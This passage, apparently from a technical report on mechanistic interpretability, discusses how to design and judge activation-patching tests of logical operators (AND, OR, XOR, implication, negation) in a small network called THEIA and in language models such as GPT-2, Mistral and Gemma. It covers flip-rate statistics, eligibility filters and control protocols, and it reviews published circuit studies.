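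Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most but advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the patching runs are done. They prefer continuous metrics for exploring a network and consider yes-or-no metrics well suited to confirming a hypothesis. *MIB* likewise uses a yes-or-no metric, interchange intervention accuracy, to test hypothesised variables on every task but one.

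Testing an operand is a confirmatory experiment because the truth table gives each expected answer in advance. The flip rate is therefore a sensible main result, and reporting R alongside it shows whether a failed flip was a near miss.

### What the eligibility filter removes

The eligibility filter removed 14 of the 1,000 OR pairs that Li built for the first network. If every network had 1,000 pairs for each operator, the filter removed 102 of 5,000 OR pairs and 281 of 5,000 AND pairs across all the networks.

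This is far more than we would expect from the networks' accuracy. In separate tests of each truth-table entry, they averaged 99.96% on "True OR False" and 99.85% on "Unknown OR False". The two error rates add up to 0.19%, so at most 0.19% of pairs would include a wrong answer. For AND, the accuracies were 99.83% and 99.80%, so at most 0.37% of pairs would.

| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs built, assuming 1,000 per network | 5,000 | 5,000 |
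| Discards expected from the accuracy tests | At most 10 | At most 19 |
| Actual discards | 102 (2.0%) | 281 (5.6%) |
| Flip rate on eligible pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Flip rate if every discarded pair counts as a failure | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| The same, for the network with the fewest eligible pairs | 96.4% | 92.0% |

Li relates the first network's 14 errors on "Unknown OR False" to noise around the 99.85% average. But in the accuracy tests, even the worst network got this entry wrong only 0.32% of the time. At that rate, 14 or more errors in 1,000 would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

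The lowest OR count is also odd, because Li attributes it to wrong answers on the base input, "True OR False", which the networks got right 99.96% of the time in the accuracy tests. The recipe for the pairs may produce harder inputs than those in the tests, some pairs may have the wrong truth values, or Li may have built fewer than 1,000 pairs for some networks. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so an experimenter who finds such a gap should inspect the discarded pairs.

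The filter matters much more in language models. In *A Implies B* (2024), Gemma and Mistral models solved a short logic problem 70% to 86% of the time. If errors on the two inputs were independent, requiring correct answers to both would keep only 49% to 74% of pairs. Two of the models were also less accurate on AND than on OR, so the filter would remove a larger share of AND pairs, and a comparison of the operators would partly reflect which pairs were kept.

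Papers also filter prompt pairs differently. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) checks only the answer to the prompt that receives the patch. This keeps 90% to 98% of pairs on two tasks and 57% to 77% on a third.

Suppose an experimenter builds 1,000 pairs, 490 pass the filter, and 441 of those flip. The flip rate is 90% on the pairs that pass. Over all 1,000 pairs, it could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the discarded pairs would have flipped, to 95%, if all of them would have.

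Patching the discarded pairs replaces this range with a measurement. The experimenter should report these pairs separately, grouped by whether the base answer, the source answer or both were wrong. Pairs with a wrong source answer can be informative. If the patch transfers the source's mistake, the site probably carries whatever caused the mistake, which is a reason to record the patched answer as well as whether it was correct.

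### How certain a perfect score is

If the true flip rate is p and the pairs are independent, the probability that all n pairs flip is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If all 4,898 pairs flip, the 95% lower bound on the true flip rate p is 99.94%. When all n pairs flip and n is large, the bound is approximately 1 − 3/n. If only x of the n pairs flip, the bound is the p at which x or more flips would have a probability of 5%. For 90 flips in 100 pairs, this is about 84%.

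The right sample size depends on the claim. Pairs from one network share the same weights, so testing more pairs improves the estimate for that network but doesn't show how the next one will turn out. For a claim about newly trained networks, the sample size is the number of networks trained, which was five for Li.

| Claim | What to count | n | Lower bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
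| The patch flips similar pairs in the first network | Pairs | 986 | 99.7% |
| The patch flips similar pairs in these five networks, on average | Pairs | 4,898 | 99.94% |
| The patch flips every tested pair in a newly trained network | Networks | 5 | 55% |
| The patch works for other operators | Operators | 2 | None, because Li didn't choose them at random |

Li would need 29 networks without a failure to raise the bound for new networks to 90%. THEIA's design already guarantees a flip on every eligible matched pair, so these bounds show what the same counts would support in a test that could fail.

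Even within one network, the pairs may not be independent. If two of Li's OR pairs have the same a, b and arithmetic operation, their base runs have the same v_ord and their source runs have the same v_ord. The pairs can differ only in the set, so they are close to being one trial. Similarly, 500 prompts made from five sentence templates provide only five trials for a claim about other wordings.

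Pooling can hide this when some trials fail. Suppose four networks have a flip rate of 100% and a fifth has 50%, with 1,000 pairs each. Pooling all 5,000 pairs gives a rate of 90% with a lower bound of about 89%. Treating each network's rate as one observation gives the same average, but the lower bound falls to about 69% (using a t-interval, which is rough for five values). The experimenter should report all five rates, because none of the networks has a flip rate of 90%.

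For R and other continuous scores, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend the bootstrap: repeating the analysis at least 100 times, each time on a new dataset of the same size drawn with replacement from the original, to see how much the result varies. When they used exact patching on individual connections in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. With that much variation, the standard error is about 10% of the average for 25 independent pairs and about 5% for 100.

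The bootstrap should resample the units the claim is about, such as whole networks or templates. It doesn't work for a perfect flip rate, because every resample of 4,898 successful flips also contains only successful flips, so the interval has zero width. The formula with 0.05^(1/n) still works in that case.

### Comparing two patches on the same pairs

An experimenter often wants to know whether one patch flips more answers than another, for example whether a real patch flips more than a random one. If both patches run on the same pairs, the right test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where the two results differ.

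| | Patch 2 flips | Patch 2 doesn't flip |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 flips | 100 | 20 |
| Patch 1 doesn't flip | 4 | 76 |

Patch 1 flips 60% of these 200 pairs and Patch 2 flips 52%. They differ on 24 pairs, of which 20 are flipped only by Patch 1 and 4 only by Patch 2. If the patches were equally effective, each of these 24 pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0015. Treating the results as two separate groups of 200 would give about 0.11, because it ignores that both patches succeed and fail on mostly the same pairs.

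McNemar's test doesn't suit Li's OR and AND results, because the OR pairs and AND pairs come from different sets and aren't matched one to one. It would suit a design that ran both operators on the same operands, provided the truth table predicts a flip for both. The test also treats the pairs as independent, so pooling pairs from several networks causes the same problem as before.

A small p-value from this test doesn't mean that the flip rate is high. Thavarasa and Sukumar report p-values between 10⁻⁵⁷ and 10⁻⁴⁷ from 214 to 256 items per test, with flip rates near 100% for one patch and near 0% for the other. But with enough pairs, a patch that flips 6% of answers can also differ significantly from one that flips 4%, and neither rate would show that the site carries the operand.

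## Designing the check on a second operator

Li's replication of the OR test on AND may not provide independent support, because "A OR False" and "A AND True" both equal A. In both cases, the network only has to copy its first operand to the output.

### What an operator does once B is fixed

With B fixed at True or False, each operator becomes a function of A alone, and there are only four possible functions:

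| | AND | OR | implies | XOR | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = True | A | always True | always True | not A | A |
| B = False | always False | A | not A | A | not A |

The table also holds when A is Unknown. The two cells that Li tested both use the function that returns A, and testing IFF with B True would test that function a third time. Negation wouldn't add a new function either, because THEIA has no negation operator and Li computes NOT A as "A implies False", which is already in the table.

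These tests also can't distinguish a site that carries A from one that carries the verdict, because A and the verdict are equal in every run. In THEIA, the Order Engine's output can't contain the verdict, because the engine receives neither the set nor the operator. A transformer has no such restriction on where the verdict can appear. In the 8-layer transformer that Li trained on the same task, a linear probe read the verdict with 86% accuracy at layer 3 and 99.9% at layer 4, so a patch at layer 5 could flip all of Li's OR and AND pairs by copying a finished answer.

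### Pairs that separate the operand from the verdict

"A implies False" and "A IFF False" both equal not A. Switching to either one doesn't show whether a patch carries the operand or the verdict if the pair is matched, meaning that the source and base differ only in A. Putting the source's A into the base recreates the source, so the patched run gives the source's answer whether the patch carries A or the verdict.

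The source therefore also has to differ in B or in the operator, as in the earlier patch from "True OR False" into "False implies False". Both prompts give True when unpatched, and only a site that carries A changes the base's answer.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made this distinction in arithmetic by pairing addition questions with equal answers, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, patching the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token had a large effect when the two answers differed and a much smaller one when they were equal. The effect of patching the attention layers barely changed. The researchers concluded that these MLPs carry the result and attention carries the operands.

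Logical operators also have pairs like this:

| Base | Source | Base with the source's A |
|---|---|---|
| False AND True = False | True AND False = False | True AND True = True |
| True OR False = True | False OR True = True | False OR False = False |
| False implies False = True | True implies True = True | True implies False = False |
| True XOR False = True | False XOR True = True | False XOR False = False |

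Pairs drawn at random contain too few cases that distinguish the operand hypothesis from the verdict hypothesis. Each operator has four inputs and so 16 base-source combinations. The two hypotheses predict different outputs on 4 of these for AND, OR and implication, and on 8 for XOR. On AND, a site that carries only the verdict would therefore score 75% when tested as an operand, the same as a patch that does nothing.

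Absorbing cells can also separate the hypotheses when the operand hypothesis predicts no change. Suppose the source is "False implies False" (True) and the base is "True AND False" (False). Patching a site that carries A leaves the answer at False, while patching a site that carries the verdict changes it to True.

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, built both kinds of prediction into their search for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value for use in a calculation. Patching those parts from a run with a different value should give that run's answer, but patching them from a run that subtracts instead of adds should change nothing. A search that used only the first requirement chose ten MLPs, mostly in late layers, which met the first requirement on 93% of test problems and the second on only 11%. A search that used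 both requirements chose nine attention heads and one MLP, mostly in the middle layers, which met them on 84% and 82% of problems respectively. The researchers suggest that the late MLPs write the finished result.

### Four checks of increasing strength

| Check | What a pass can reject | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the patch under another operator | The site matters only under the original operator | Whether the site carries the operand or the verdict, if the pairs are matched |
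| 2. Move A's activation from a run under one operator into a run under another | Each operator needs its own code for A | Whether every part of the activation is needed |
| 3. Patch the site thought to hold the operator | The operator reaches the output only by other routes | How the network combines the operator with the operands |
| 4. Fit a subspace on some operators and test it, unchanged, on another | The subspace works only for the operators used to find it | Which sequence of logic gates the network uses |

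A failure on check 1 doesn't necessarily mean the original result was wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that a model can take an explicit intermediate step on one task and show no sign of it on a similar one. They could read the English antonym from Llama 3 (3B)'s middle layers when the model gave the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, but they couldn't find the director when it gave the birth year of a film's director. A network might similarly represent an operand explicitly for OR but not for XOR.

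### Moving an operand between operators

Check 2 adds nothing in THEIA because v_ord doesn't depend on the operator. Copying the vector from an OR run instead of an AND run with the same numbers patches in the same 128 values.

In most transformer language models, the state at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so the state at an operand can include information about the operator only if the operator comes first. In "True OR False", the state at "True" cannot depend on "OR", so check 2 is trivial there too. To avoid this, the experimenter can write the operator first, as in "OR(True, False)", or patch a later position.

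Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, encountered the same constraint. When they placed the logical expression before the facts, changing a fact couldn't affect the model's state at the expression's tokens, so patching those tokens had no effect "by construction". In their data, changing the order could also reduce the number of eligible pairs. Qwen3-8B answered both prompts in a pair correctly 75% of the time with the facts first and 54% with the expression first, although Mistral-7B's share rose from 35% to 40%.

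Thavarasa and Sukumar apply a version of check 2 to rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In one of their pairs, the base uses this rule with a number above 5, so the answer is "dog". The source swaps the two animals and uses a number that isn't above 5, so its answer is also "dog". Patching changes the base's answer to "cat" if the site carries the truth value of the condition, but leaves it as "dog" if the site carries the answer word.

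### Patching the operator itself

For check 3, the predictions depend on how many of the four operand pairs give different answers under the two operators:

| | OR | implies | XOR | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OR | | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| implies | | | 3 | 1 |
| XOR | | | | 4 |

OR and XOR differ only on "True, True", so a perfect patch from XOR into OR flips only 25% of answers if an experimenter uses all four operand pairs equally often. AND and OR differ when exactly one operand is True, so their expected rate is 50%. For AND and XOR, it is 75%.

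The direction of the flips matters as well. A patch from OR into AND should only change False to True, so a vector that pushes the network towards True could produce every predicted flip. "False AND False" is an essential control because it should stay False. A patch from XOR into AND should change "True AND True" to False and "True AND False" to True, and a constant push towards one answer couldn't do both.

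As with operands, a source that differs only in the operator can't separate the operator from the verdict. The two pairs below can, because in each the base and source have the same answer, and moving A or B alone also leaves that answer unchanged.

| Base | Source | Base with the source's operator |
|---|---|---|
| True AND False = False | False XOR False = False | True XOR False = True |
| True OR True = True | True XOR False = True | True XOR True = False |

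To find a candidate site in GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues kept the numbers fixed and changed "sum" to "product". They found large effects in the early MLPs at the operator's tokens, and later at the last token, in the same attention and MLP layers that mattered for the operands. The early site is a better place to start because patching the last token might also change information about the operands. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates operator effects from operand effects by running the same patches on different sets of prompt pairs. In its operand test, the numbers change while the required operations stay the same.

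In THEIA, the operator is a direct input to the Logic Engine, so replacing that input just gives the network a different problem. A useful patch has to be made inside the engine, which has three parallel parts that Li calls conjunctive, disjunctive and implicative. These names describe the design and may not match what each part learned. A version with one undivided network instead of the three parts also learned all 12 of the rules with Unknown that Li checked. An experimenter could copy the conjunctive part's output from an AND run into an OR run to test whether that output carries the operator.

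Changing the input is a weaker test than activation patching because it shows which inputs determine each operator, but not where the network represents the operators. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a model to infer two operators from a short sequence of values. Replacing some of the values changed the inferred operator as predicted 77% to 100% of the time. Replacing the values that determine the first operator left the second unchanged 94% to 100% of the time.

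### Holding out an operator

Check 4 uses distributed alignment search to find directions that carry A under, for example, AND, OR and implication. The experimenter then freezes those directions and patches along them under XOR. Refitting them on XOR would invalidate the check, because the search could find different directions that work only under XOR.

The training data need pairs that separate A from the verdict. If they contained only "A AND True" and "A OR False", the verdict would always equal A, and the search could find the verdict instead of A while still fitting every example. Davies and colleagues followed a similar plan with whole components, which they chose using addition and subtraction and then tested on multiplication.

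A learned subspace can fail even on new examples of the task it was trained on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,024 pairs of addition problems to find subspaces for the carried digit in two versions of a model. Each subspace covered about half of the activation's dimensions. On 64 new pairs, patching the subspace produced the predicted answer for only 1 pair (1.6%) in one version and 8 pairs (12.5%) in the other.

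A very flexible search has the opposite problem. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that any network can match any algorithm if the search can map one to the other without restriction. The paper therefore uses only linear subspaces and reports how far they exceed a baseline that includes random subspaces. An experimenter should run the same baseline on the held-out operator.

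XOR is demanding to hold out because changing A from False to True raises the verdict when B is False and lowers it when B is True. Implication is another good choice because it inverts A. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained transformers on data that left out certain combinations of operators. The networks could handle most of the missing combinations, but they failed when NOT was applied to an operator it had never preceded in training. In check 4, the network has already learned every operator, and only the search for the subspace leaves one out. Still, their result suggests that a network may handle negation separately for each operator, in which case directions fitted on AND and OR could fail on implication.

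Passing all four checks doesn't identify the full algorithm. XOR can be computed as "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)" or as "(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)", and both formulas use the same A. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth and shows that more than one explanation can meet the usual criteria in the same small network.

### A protocol for AND, OR, implication and XOR

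The protocol below tests whether a site carries A under all four operators. Each row pairs a base and a source that have the same answer. Patching the site changes the answer if the site carries only A, but not if it carries only B, only the operator or only the verdict. The last column is a control that patches the same saved activation into a different base, where the answer should stay the same.

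| Base | Source | Predicted change | B in the source | Control base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True AND True | False OR True | True to False | Same | True OR True |
| False AND True | True AND False | False to True | Different | False AND False |
| True OR False | False XOR True | True to False | Different | True OR True |
| False OR False | True AND False | False to True | Same | False AND False |
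| True implies False | False AND False | False to True | Same | True AND False |
| False implies False | True implies True | True to False | Different | False OR True |
| False XOR True | True OR True | True to False | Same | False OR True |
| False XOR False | True AND False | False to True | Same | False AND False |

For each operator, one patch should change the answer from True to False and another should change it from False to True. The controls, in which the answer should stay the same, detect an activation that only pushes the network towards one answer. For example, patching the activation from "False OR True" into "True AND True" should change the answer to False, but patching it into "True OR True" should leave the answer at True.

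The pattern of failures can show what else the site carries:

| Rows where the answer changes | What the site carries |
|---|---|
| All eight | A alone |
| Only the five with the same B | Both operands |
| Only the three with a different B | A and the operator |
| None | Possibly the verdict, or A, B and the operator together |

For instance, if the site carries A and the operator, the patch in the first row turns "True AND True" into "False OR True", which is still True. An irrelevant site would also leave all eight answers unchanged, so the experimenter should first confirm that patching the site flips answers on matched pairs.

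The steps are:

1. Write at least 100 eligible pairs for each row, with different words or numbers in the base and source.
2. Choose the site on a separate set of pairs, then keep it fixed.
3. Run the eight patches and their controls.
4. Run the two operator patches from the previous table at the candidate operator site. Run them at the operand site as well, where they should change nothing.
5. Fit a subspace for A without using XOR in any base or source, and test it on the two XOR rows. The search can replace "False XOR True" in the third row with "False OR True".

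*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) includes two controls that are useful here. Self-patches replace an activation with itself, and shuffled sources replace it with one from an unrelated problem. In this protocol, the shuffled source should have the same A as the base but a different answer. For example, patching from "True AND False" into "True AND True" should leave the answer at True.

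Thavarasa and Sukumar fixed their thresholds before running their main experiment: at least 85% accuracy, a flip rate of at least 60% where they predicted a change, and at most 20% where they predicted none. The requirements below adapt those numbers to 100 independent pairs per row:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on each of the 16 truth-table entries | At least 85% |
| Self-patches | No answers change |
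| Each of the eight operand patches | At least 69 predicted changes |
| Each of the two operator patches, at the operator site | At least 69 predicted changes |
| Operator patches at the operand site | At most 13 changes each |
| Absorbing controls, shuffled sources and random vectors of the same length | At most 13 changes each |
| The frozen subspace on XOR | At least 69 predicted changes in both rows, and at most 13 for a random subspace |

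The counts allow for chance. A site with a true flip rate of 60% would produce 69 or more changes in 100 less than 5% of the time, and a control with a true rate of 20% would produce 13 or fewer less than 5% of the time. But 60% is still a low threshold, and showing that the site carries A on nearly every input would require a higher one.

The check needs a small adjustment for THEIA because Li names only AND, OR, implication and IFF as its operators, although the operator probe has five classes. The XOR rows can become "True IFF True" with the source "False OR True", and "True IFF False" with the source "False AND False". The third row again needs "False OR True" as its source. Since v_ord can't carry B or the operator, any failures would probably come from traces of the source's numbers.

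A threshold set in advance can also produce a failure that depends on the choice of layer. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested 18 combinations of model and language, and Qwen3-8B in Tamil missed the 60% threshold with a flip rate of 57% at the layer their rule had selected. The same combination passed at the layer two before it, but they kept to the rule and reported 17 passes.

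## What patching has found about logical operators in language models

The main patching studies of logical operators in language models concentrate on AND, OR and negation, and each covers only part of this protocol. Most were designed to find where a model does its reasoning, so they give only indirect evidence on whether two operators use the same parts of the model. Some of their results are also no better than a patch with no effect could produce.

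### Operands and NOTs in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Pîslar and colleagues tested the widest set of hypotheses about what a site might carry. Their version of GPT-2 small evaluates 64 expressions of the form OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y)), where B is AND or OR and each OP is either NOT or nothing. There are two natural ways to evaluate all 64 correctly.

The direct method applies the inner NOTs first, turning X into X′ and Y into Y′, then combines them with the operator B and applies the outer NOT last. The other method uses De Morgan's laws to push the outer NOT inwards, so that NOT (NOT X AND Y) becomes X OR NOT Y. The first operand is now V, the value of X after both the inner and the outer NOT, and an outer NOT also swaps AND with OR. The two methods compute different intermediate values, so patching can distinguish them.

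For each quantity, the researchers used distributed alignment search to fit a 256-dimensional subspace at each of the 12 layers, across all 15 token positions. The hypotheses' scores begin to diverge at layer 10, where the raw operand X scores lower than X′. This suggests that GPT-2 has applied the inner NOT by that layer.

No single quantity explained every patch at layer 10, so the researchers divided the inputs among several hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they looked for a large group of inputs where patching between any two gives the predicted answer. They then repeated the search on the leftover inputs with another hypothesis. The last column below is worked out from the truth tables.

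| Hypotheses allowed | Inputs covered if every patch must succeed | Most that a patch with no effect could cover |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity | 50% or less | 50% |
| OP2 and X′ | 75% | 75% |
| OP2 and V | 88% | 75% |

A patch with no effect does this well because the method allows some inputs to be left out of the score. When the base and source both come from the 32 inputs where X′ is True, they have the same X′, so the hypothesis predicts no change and the patch scores 100%. Of the other 32 inputs, the 16 with no NOT in front of X fit the OP2 hypothesis in the same way, which brings the total to 48 of 64.

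Pîslar and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is in different computational states on different inputs. The third row supports this, because it covers 56 inputs, eight more than a patch with no effect could. The first two rows don't, because a patch with no effect could match their scores. The researchers also report that every hypothesis covers all 64 inputs if only 80% of patches have to succeed, but for most of the quantities, a patch with no effect would already succeed about 75% of the time.

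This experiment includes both check 2 and check 3. The base and source often have different operators, so testing X′ moves an operand between AND and OR, and testing B patches the operator itself. But the scores combine the two operators, so if a subspace worked perfectly for AND and poorly for OR, the only sign would be a lower average.

### Which fact a model cites under "and" and "or"

*A Implies B* used pretrained models without fine-tuning them. A typical problem has this form:

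- Rules: P or Q implies R; S implies T.
- Facts: P is true, Q is false, S is true.
- Question: the truth value of R.

The prompt also contains a few solved examples, from which the model learns to answer with a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "P is true". The researchers measured only the first word of the proof, so the measured output is the name of a variable rather than a truth value.

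Changing the question from R to T changes the correct first word from P to S. Patching attention heads between such prompts revealed four groups of heads in both Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One group finds the rule that the question is about, a second carries that information to the end of the prompt, a third reads the facts, and the fourth selects the variable to name. The attention patterns fit these roles. For example, one of Mistral's rule-finding heads puts 93% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule.

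To test whether these heads are enough, the researchers ran each model on one prompt but set the activations of all its other attention heads to their values from the prompt with the other question. In the table, 1 means the model scores the answer to the prompt it was run on above the other prompt's answer by the usual margin, and −1 means it scores the other prompt's answer higher by the same margin.

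| Heads that run normally | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-finding heads | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| All but the heads that carry the rule forward | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-reading heads | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| All but the answer-selecting heads | −0.89 | −1.11 |

Gemma's four groups contain only 13 heads, so this is a compact account of how the model gets from the question to the answer, but not of how it computes OR. Both prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the frozen heads already hold the correct information about both. The test therefore can't show whether the 13 heads would be enough to carry a change in a fact or in the operator.

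A separate experiment on Mistral changed the facts, making P false and Q true. Under OR, R is still true, but the proof should now start with Q. An attention head's weights come from comparing a "query" at the reading position with a "key" at each position it could read from. Patching the keys in the fact sentences for four heads, including two of the fact-reading heads, moved the score 34% of the way to the new answer. Patching the query of one answer-selecting head moved it 28% of the way. These effects are sizeable for such small parts of the model, but neither would usually flip the answer.

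### Swapping "and" for "or"

The two smaller models worked only on "or" problems. Gemma-2-27B worked on both operators, and the researchers patched it between prompts that differed only in "and" or "or", with one fact true and the other false. The proof should cite the true fact under "or", because one true premise is enough to apply the rule, and the false fact under "and", because one false premise is enough to block it.

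Many of the heads that had an effect carry information forward or select the answer. Two others, L23H13 and L23H31, attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule and have the strongest direct effects on the answer-selecting heads. *A Implies B* calls these two logical-operator heads.

This is check 3, and it shares a weakness with every patch whose source differs from the base only in the operator. The correct first word changes too, so a head that carries the name of the answer would also pass. The attention patterns make it more likely that these two heads carry the operator, but another patch could test this directly. Suppose the base is "P and Q" with P true and Q false, so the unpatched answer is Q. The table shows the expected answer after patching a head from each of three sources.

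| Source | Source's own answer | If the head carries the facts | If it carries the operator | If it carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", P false, Q true | P | P | Q | P |
| "P or Q", P true, Q false | P | Q | P | P |
| "P or Q", P false, Q true | Q | P | P | Q |

The experiment on Gemma-2-27B corresponds to the second row, where patching a head that carries the operator would give the same result as patching one that carries the answer. In the third row the two results would differ, and the prompts for that test would need no new material. The test still could not distinguish a head that carries the answer from one that carries both the facts and the operator.

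*A Implies B* also suggests that the logical-operator heads are missing or unimportant in Gemma-2-9B. But the researchers found these heads in the larger model by swapping the operator, and they never ran that test on Gemma-2-9B. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the heads depend on model size.

For comparison, the researchers trained 3-layer transformers on this task alone. In these small networks, the second layer already holds a partial answer at the question, and the steps are much harder to separate. Mistral and Gemma do little of the computation before the question appears. A mechanism found in a small network trained for one task, as THEIA was, may differ considerably in a pretrained model.

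### One sequence of layers for eleven rules

Chen and colleagues covered the largest number of logical forms. Their problems use 11 categories of rule, including distributivity, commutativity and De Morgan's laws, and take one or two steps to solve. A one-step prompt gives the values of A and B, and the model must evaluate an expression such as (¬A or ¬B). The source and base prompts differ in one fact, which changes the answer. The researchers built 20,000 pairs for each of two prompt orders and tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

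The first experiment replaced the activations of the facts, the expression or the question with an average, one layer at a time. Removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. This sequence held in all four models and both prompt orders, although the stages came earlier in Llama and Mistral than in Qwen3.

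Activation patching gave similar results. When the facts came first, patching had the largest effect at the changed truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers.

The beginning and end of that sequence were certain in advance, as they are for any eligible pair of matched prompts. The middle step, where the expression's last token carries the changed fact, is the informative result. It comes only from the prompts with the facts first, because it can't occur when the expression comes first.

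The study amounts to check 1 on a large scale, with a loose standard for calling two mechanisms the same. The main results average over the rules and compare layers and token types. Two rules could follow the same sequence while using different heads, or different directions at the same token. The averages would also hide a single rule that works differently from the other ten.

The eligible pairs may also include some lucky guesses. A model that guessed True or False at random would get both inputs right 25% of the time. With the facts first, Mistral got both right 35% of the time and Llama 38%, which isn't far above chance, while Qwen3-8B got both right 75% of the time. The Qwen3 results are therefore stronger evidence about how a model solves these problems.

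An earlier version of the study, which used only the Qwen3 models, sorted attention heads by what they attend to. Some attend to the commas between statements, some gather information within a statement, and others attend back to the truth values. The heads kept these patterns even on problems the models got wrong. A model can therefore show an attention pattern that looks right for an operator and still compute the operator incorrectly.

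### How models combine "not" with a concept

Negation has only one operand, so no second operand can hide the effect of changing it. But in ordinary language, a model can react to "not" without changing its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with the same prompts without "not". They wrote each of 162 questions in four templates and compared the model's scores for two answers, one right with "not" and one right without it.

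| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer without "not" | 95.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Right answer with "not" | 50.5% | 45.2% | 54.0% |
| "Not" moves the scores in the right direction | 97.4% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Right answer with "not", late attention disabled | 67.8% | 65.9% | 68.7% |

"Not" almost always shifts the scores in the right direction, but in about half of the prompts the shift is too small to change the top answer. The usual eligibility filter would discard those prompts, even though negation shifts the model's scores in nearly all of them. For negation, a score such as R is therefore more informative than a flip rate alone.

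The last row helps explain the errors. From some layer onwards, the researchers let each position attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy rose by 15 to 21 points in the three models, which suggests that late attention heads promote words associated with the concept even when the prompt negates it. These figures are for the best starting layer in each model, so they are somewhat optimistic.

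Zhou and colleagues then tested two explanations of how negation works when it succeeds. The model could suppress words related to the concept, or it could construct a new representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". They found both in Llama and Mistral, but construction contributed more. Attention first brings information about "not" to the position of the concept. Attention in the middle layers then moves the combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of examples, this attention output promotes words that fit the negated phrase.

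The right place to patch depends on where the model applies "not" to the concept. Before that point, the site holds only the operand. After it, the site may hold the operand and the operator combined, so a patch would move both. Everyday "not" is also looser than logical negation, because the opposite of "gas" depends on what else the sentence could be about, while the opposite of True is always False.

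*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looks separately for heads and neurons that suppress the original answer, those that promote the right category of answer, and those that favour particular words within that category. It then fits separate subspaces for the category and the choice of word, and tests them on predictions that the search didn't use.

### A negation circuit that barely affects natural text

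Other work claims that a few heads handle negation in many wordings. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences for GPT-2 small. They measured how much negation changes the probability of a target word t:

score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

Patching attention heads from the affirmative run into the negated run, using 938 pairs about abilities such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", identified a few heads in layers 4 to 6, mainly L5H11 and L4H4. On 402 other pairs, setting these heads to zero raised the score for all five wordings tested ("never", "does not", "doesn't", "cannot" and "can't"). Random heads had little effect, and replacing activations with themselves had none.

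The researchers also replaced the selected heads' outputs with those from the affirmative run, which they call a rescue. This raised the score further. They conclude that the heads carry affirmative evidence, but the definition of the score suggests otherwise. A patch that turned the negated run completely into the affirmative run would make the two probabilities equal and the score 0. The average score for the ability sentences was 0.96 before any intervention, so a rise means the patched run moved further from the affirmative run. The heads clearly influence the target word, but on average they don't carry the difference between the two sentences in the way a mediator would. They may be counteracting other parts of the network.

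The effect almost disappears on xNot360, a set of 360 more natural sentence pairs:

| Selected heads | Average score on xNot360 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.762 |
| Set to zero | 0.755 |
| Replaced with affirmative activations | 0.764 |

In natural text, setting the heads to zero lowers the score, whereas it raised the score on the template sentences. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads respond to different cues in natural text. The relevant comparison for activation patching is between the third row and the first, though they describe the third row as a recovery from the second. Replacing the heads' activations changed the score by 0.002, or about 0.3%, so the heads account for almost none of the difference that negation makes on these sentences.

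The experiment applies a version of check 1 within a single operator. It shows that the heads affect how the model processes several wordings of "not" in template sentences, but it gives no evidence about AND or OR.

### Rules that a model infers from examples

In all these prompts, the operator appears as a word or a symbol. A Brown University project, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), used prompts that omit the operator. The researchers gave a small Llama 3.1 model a list of objects labelled True or False according to a hidden rule, such as "not a circle" or "blue or a circle". The model then had to label a new object and state the rule in words.

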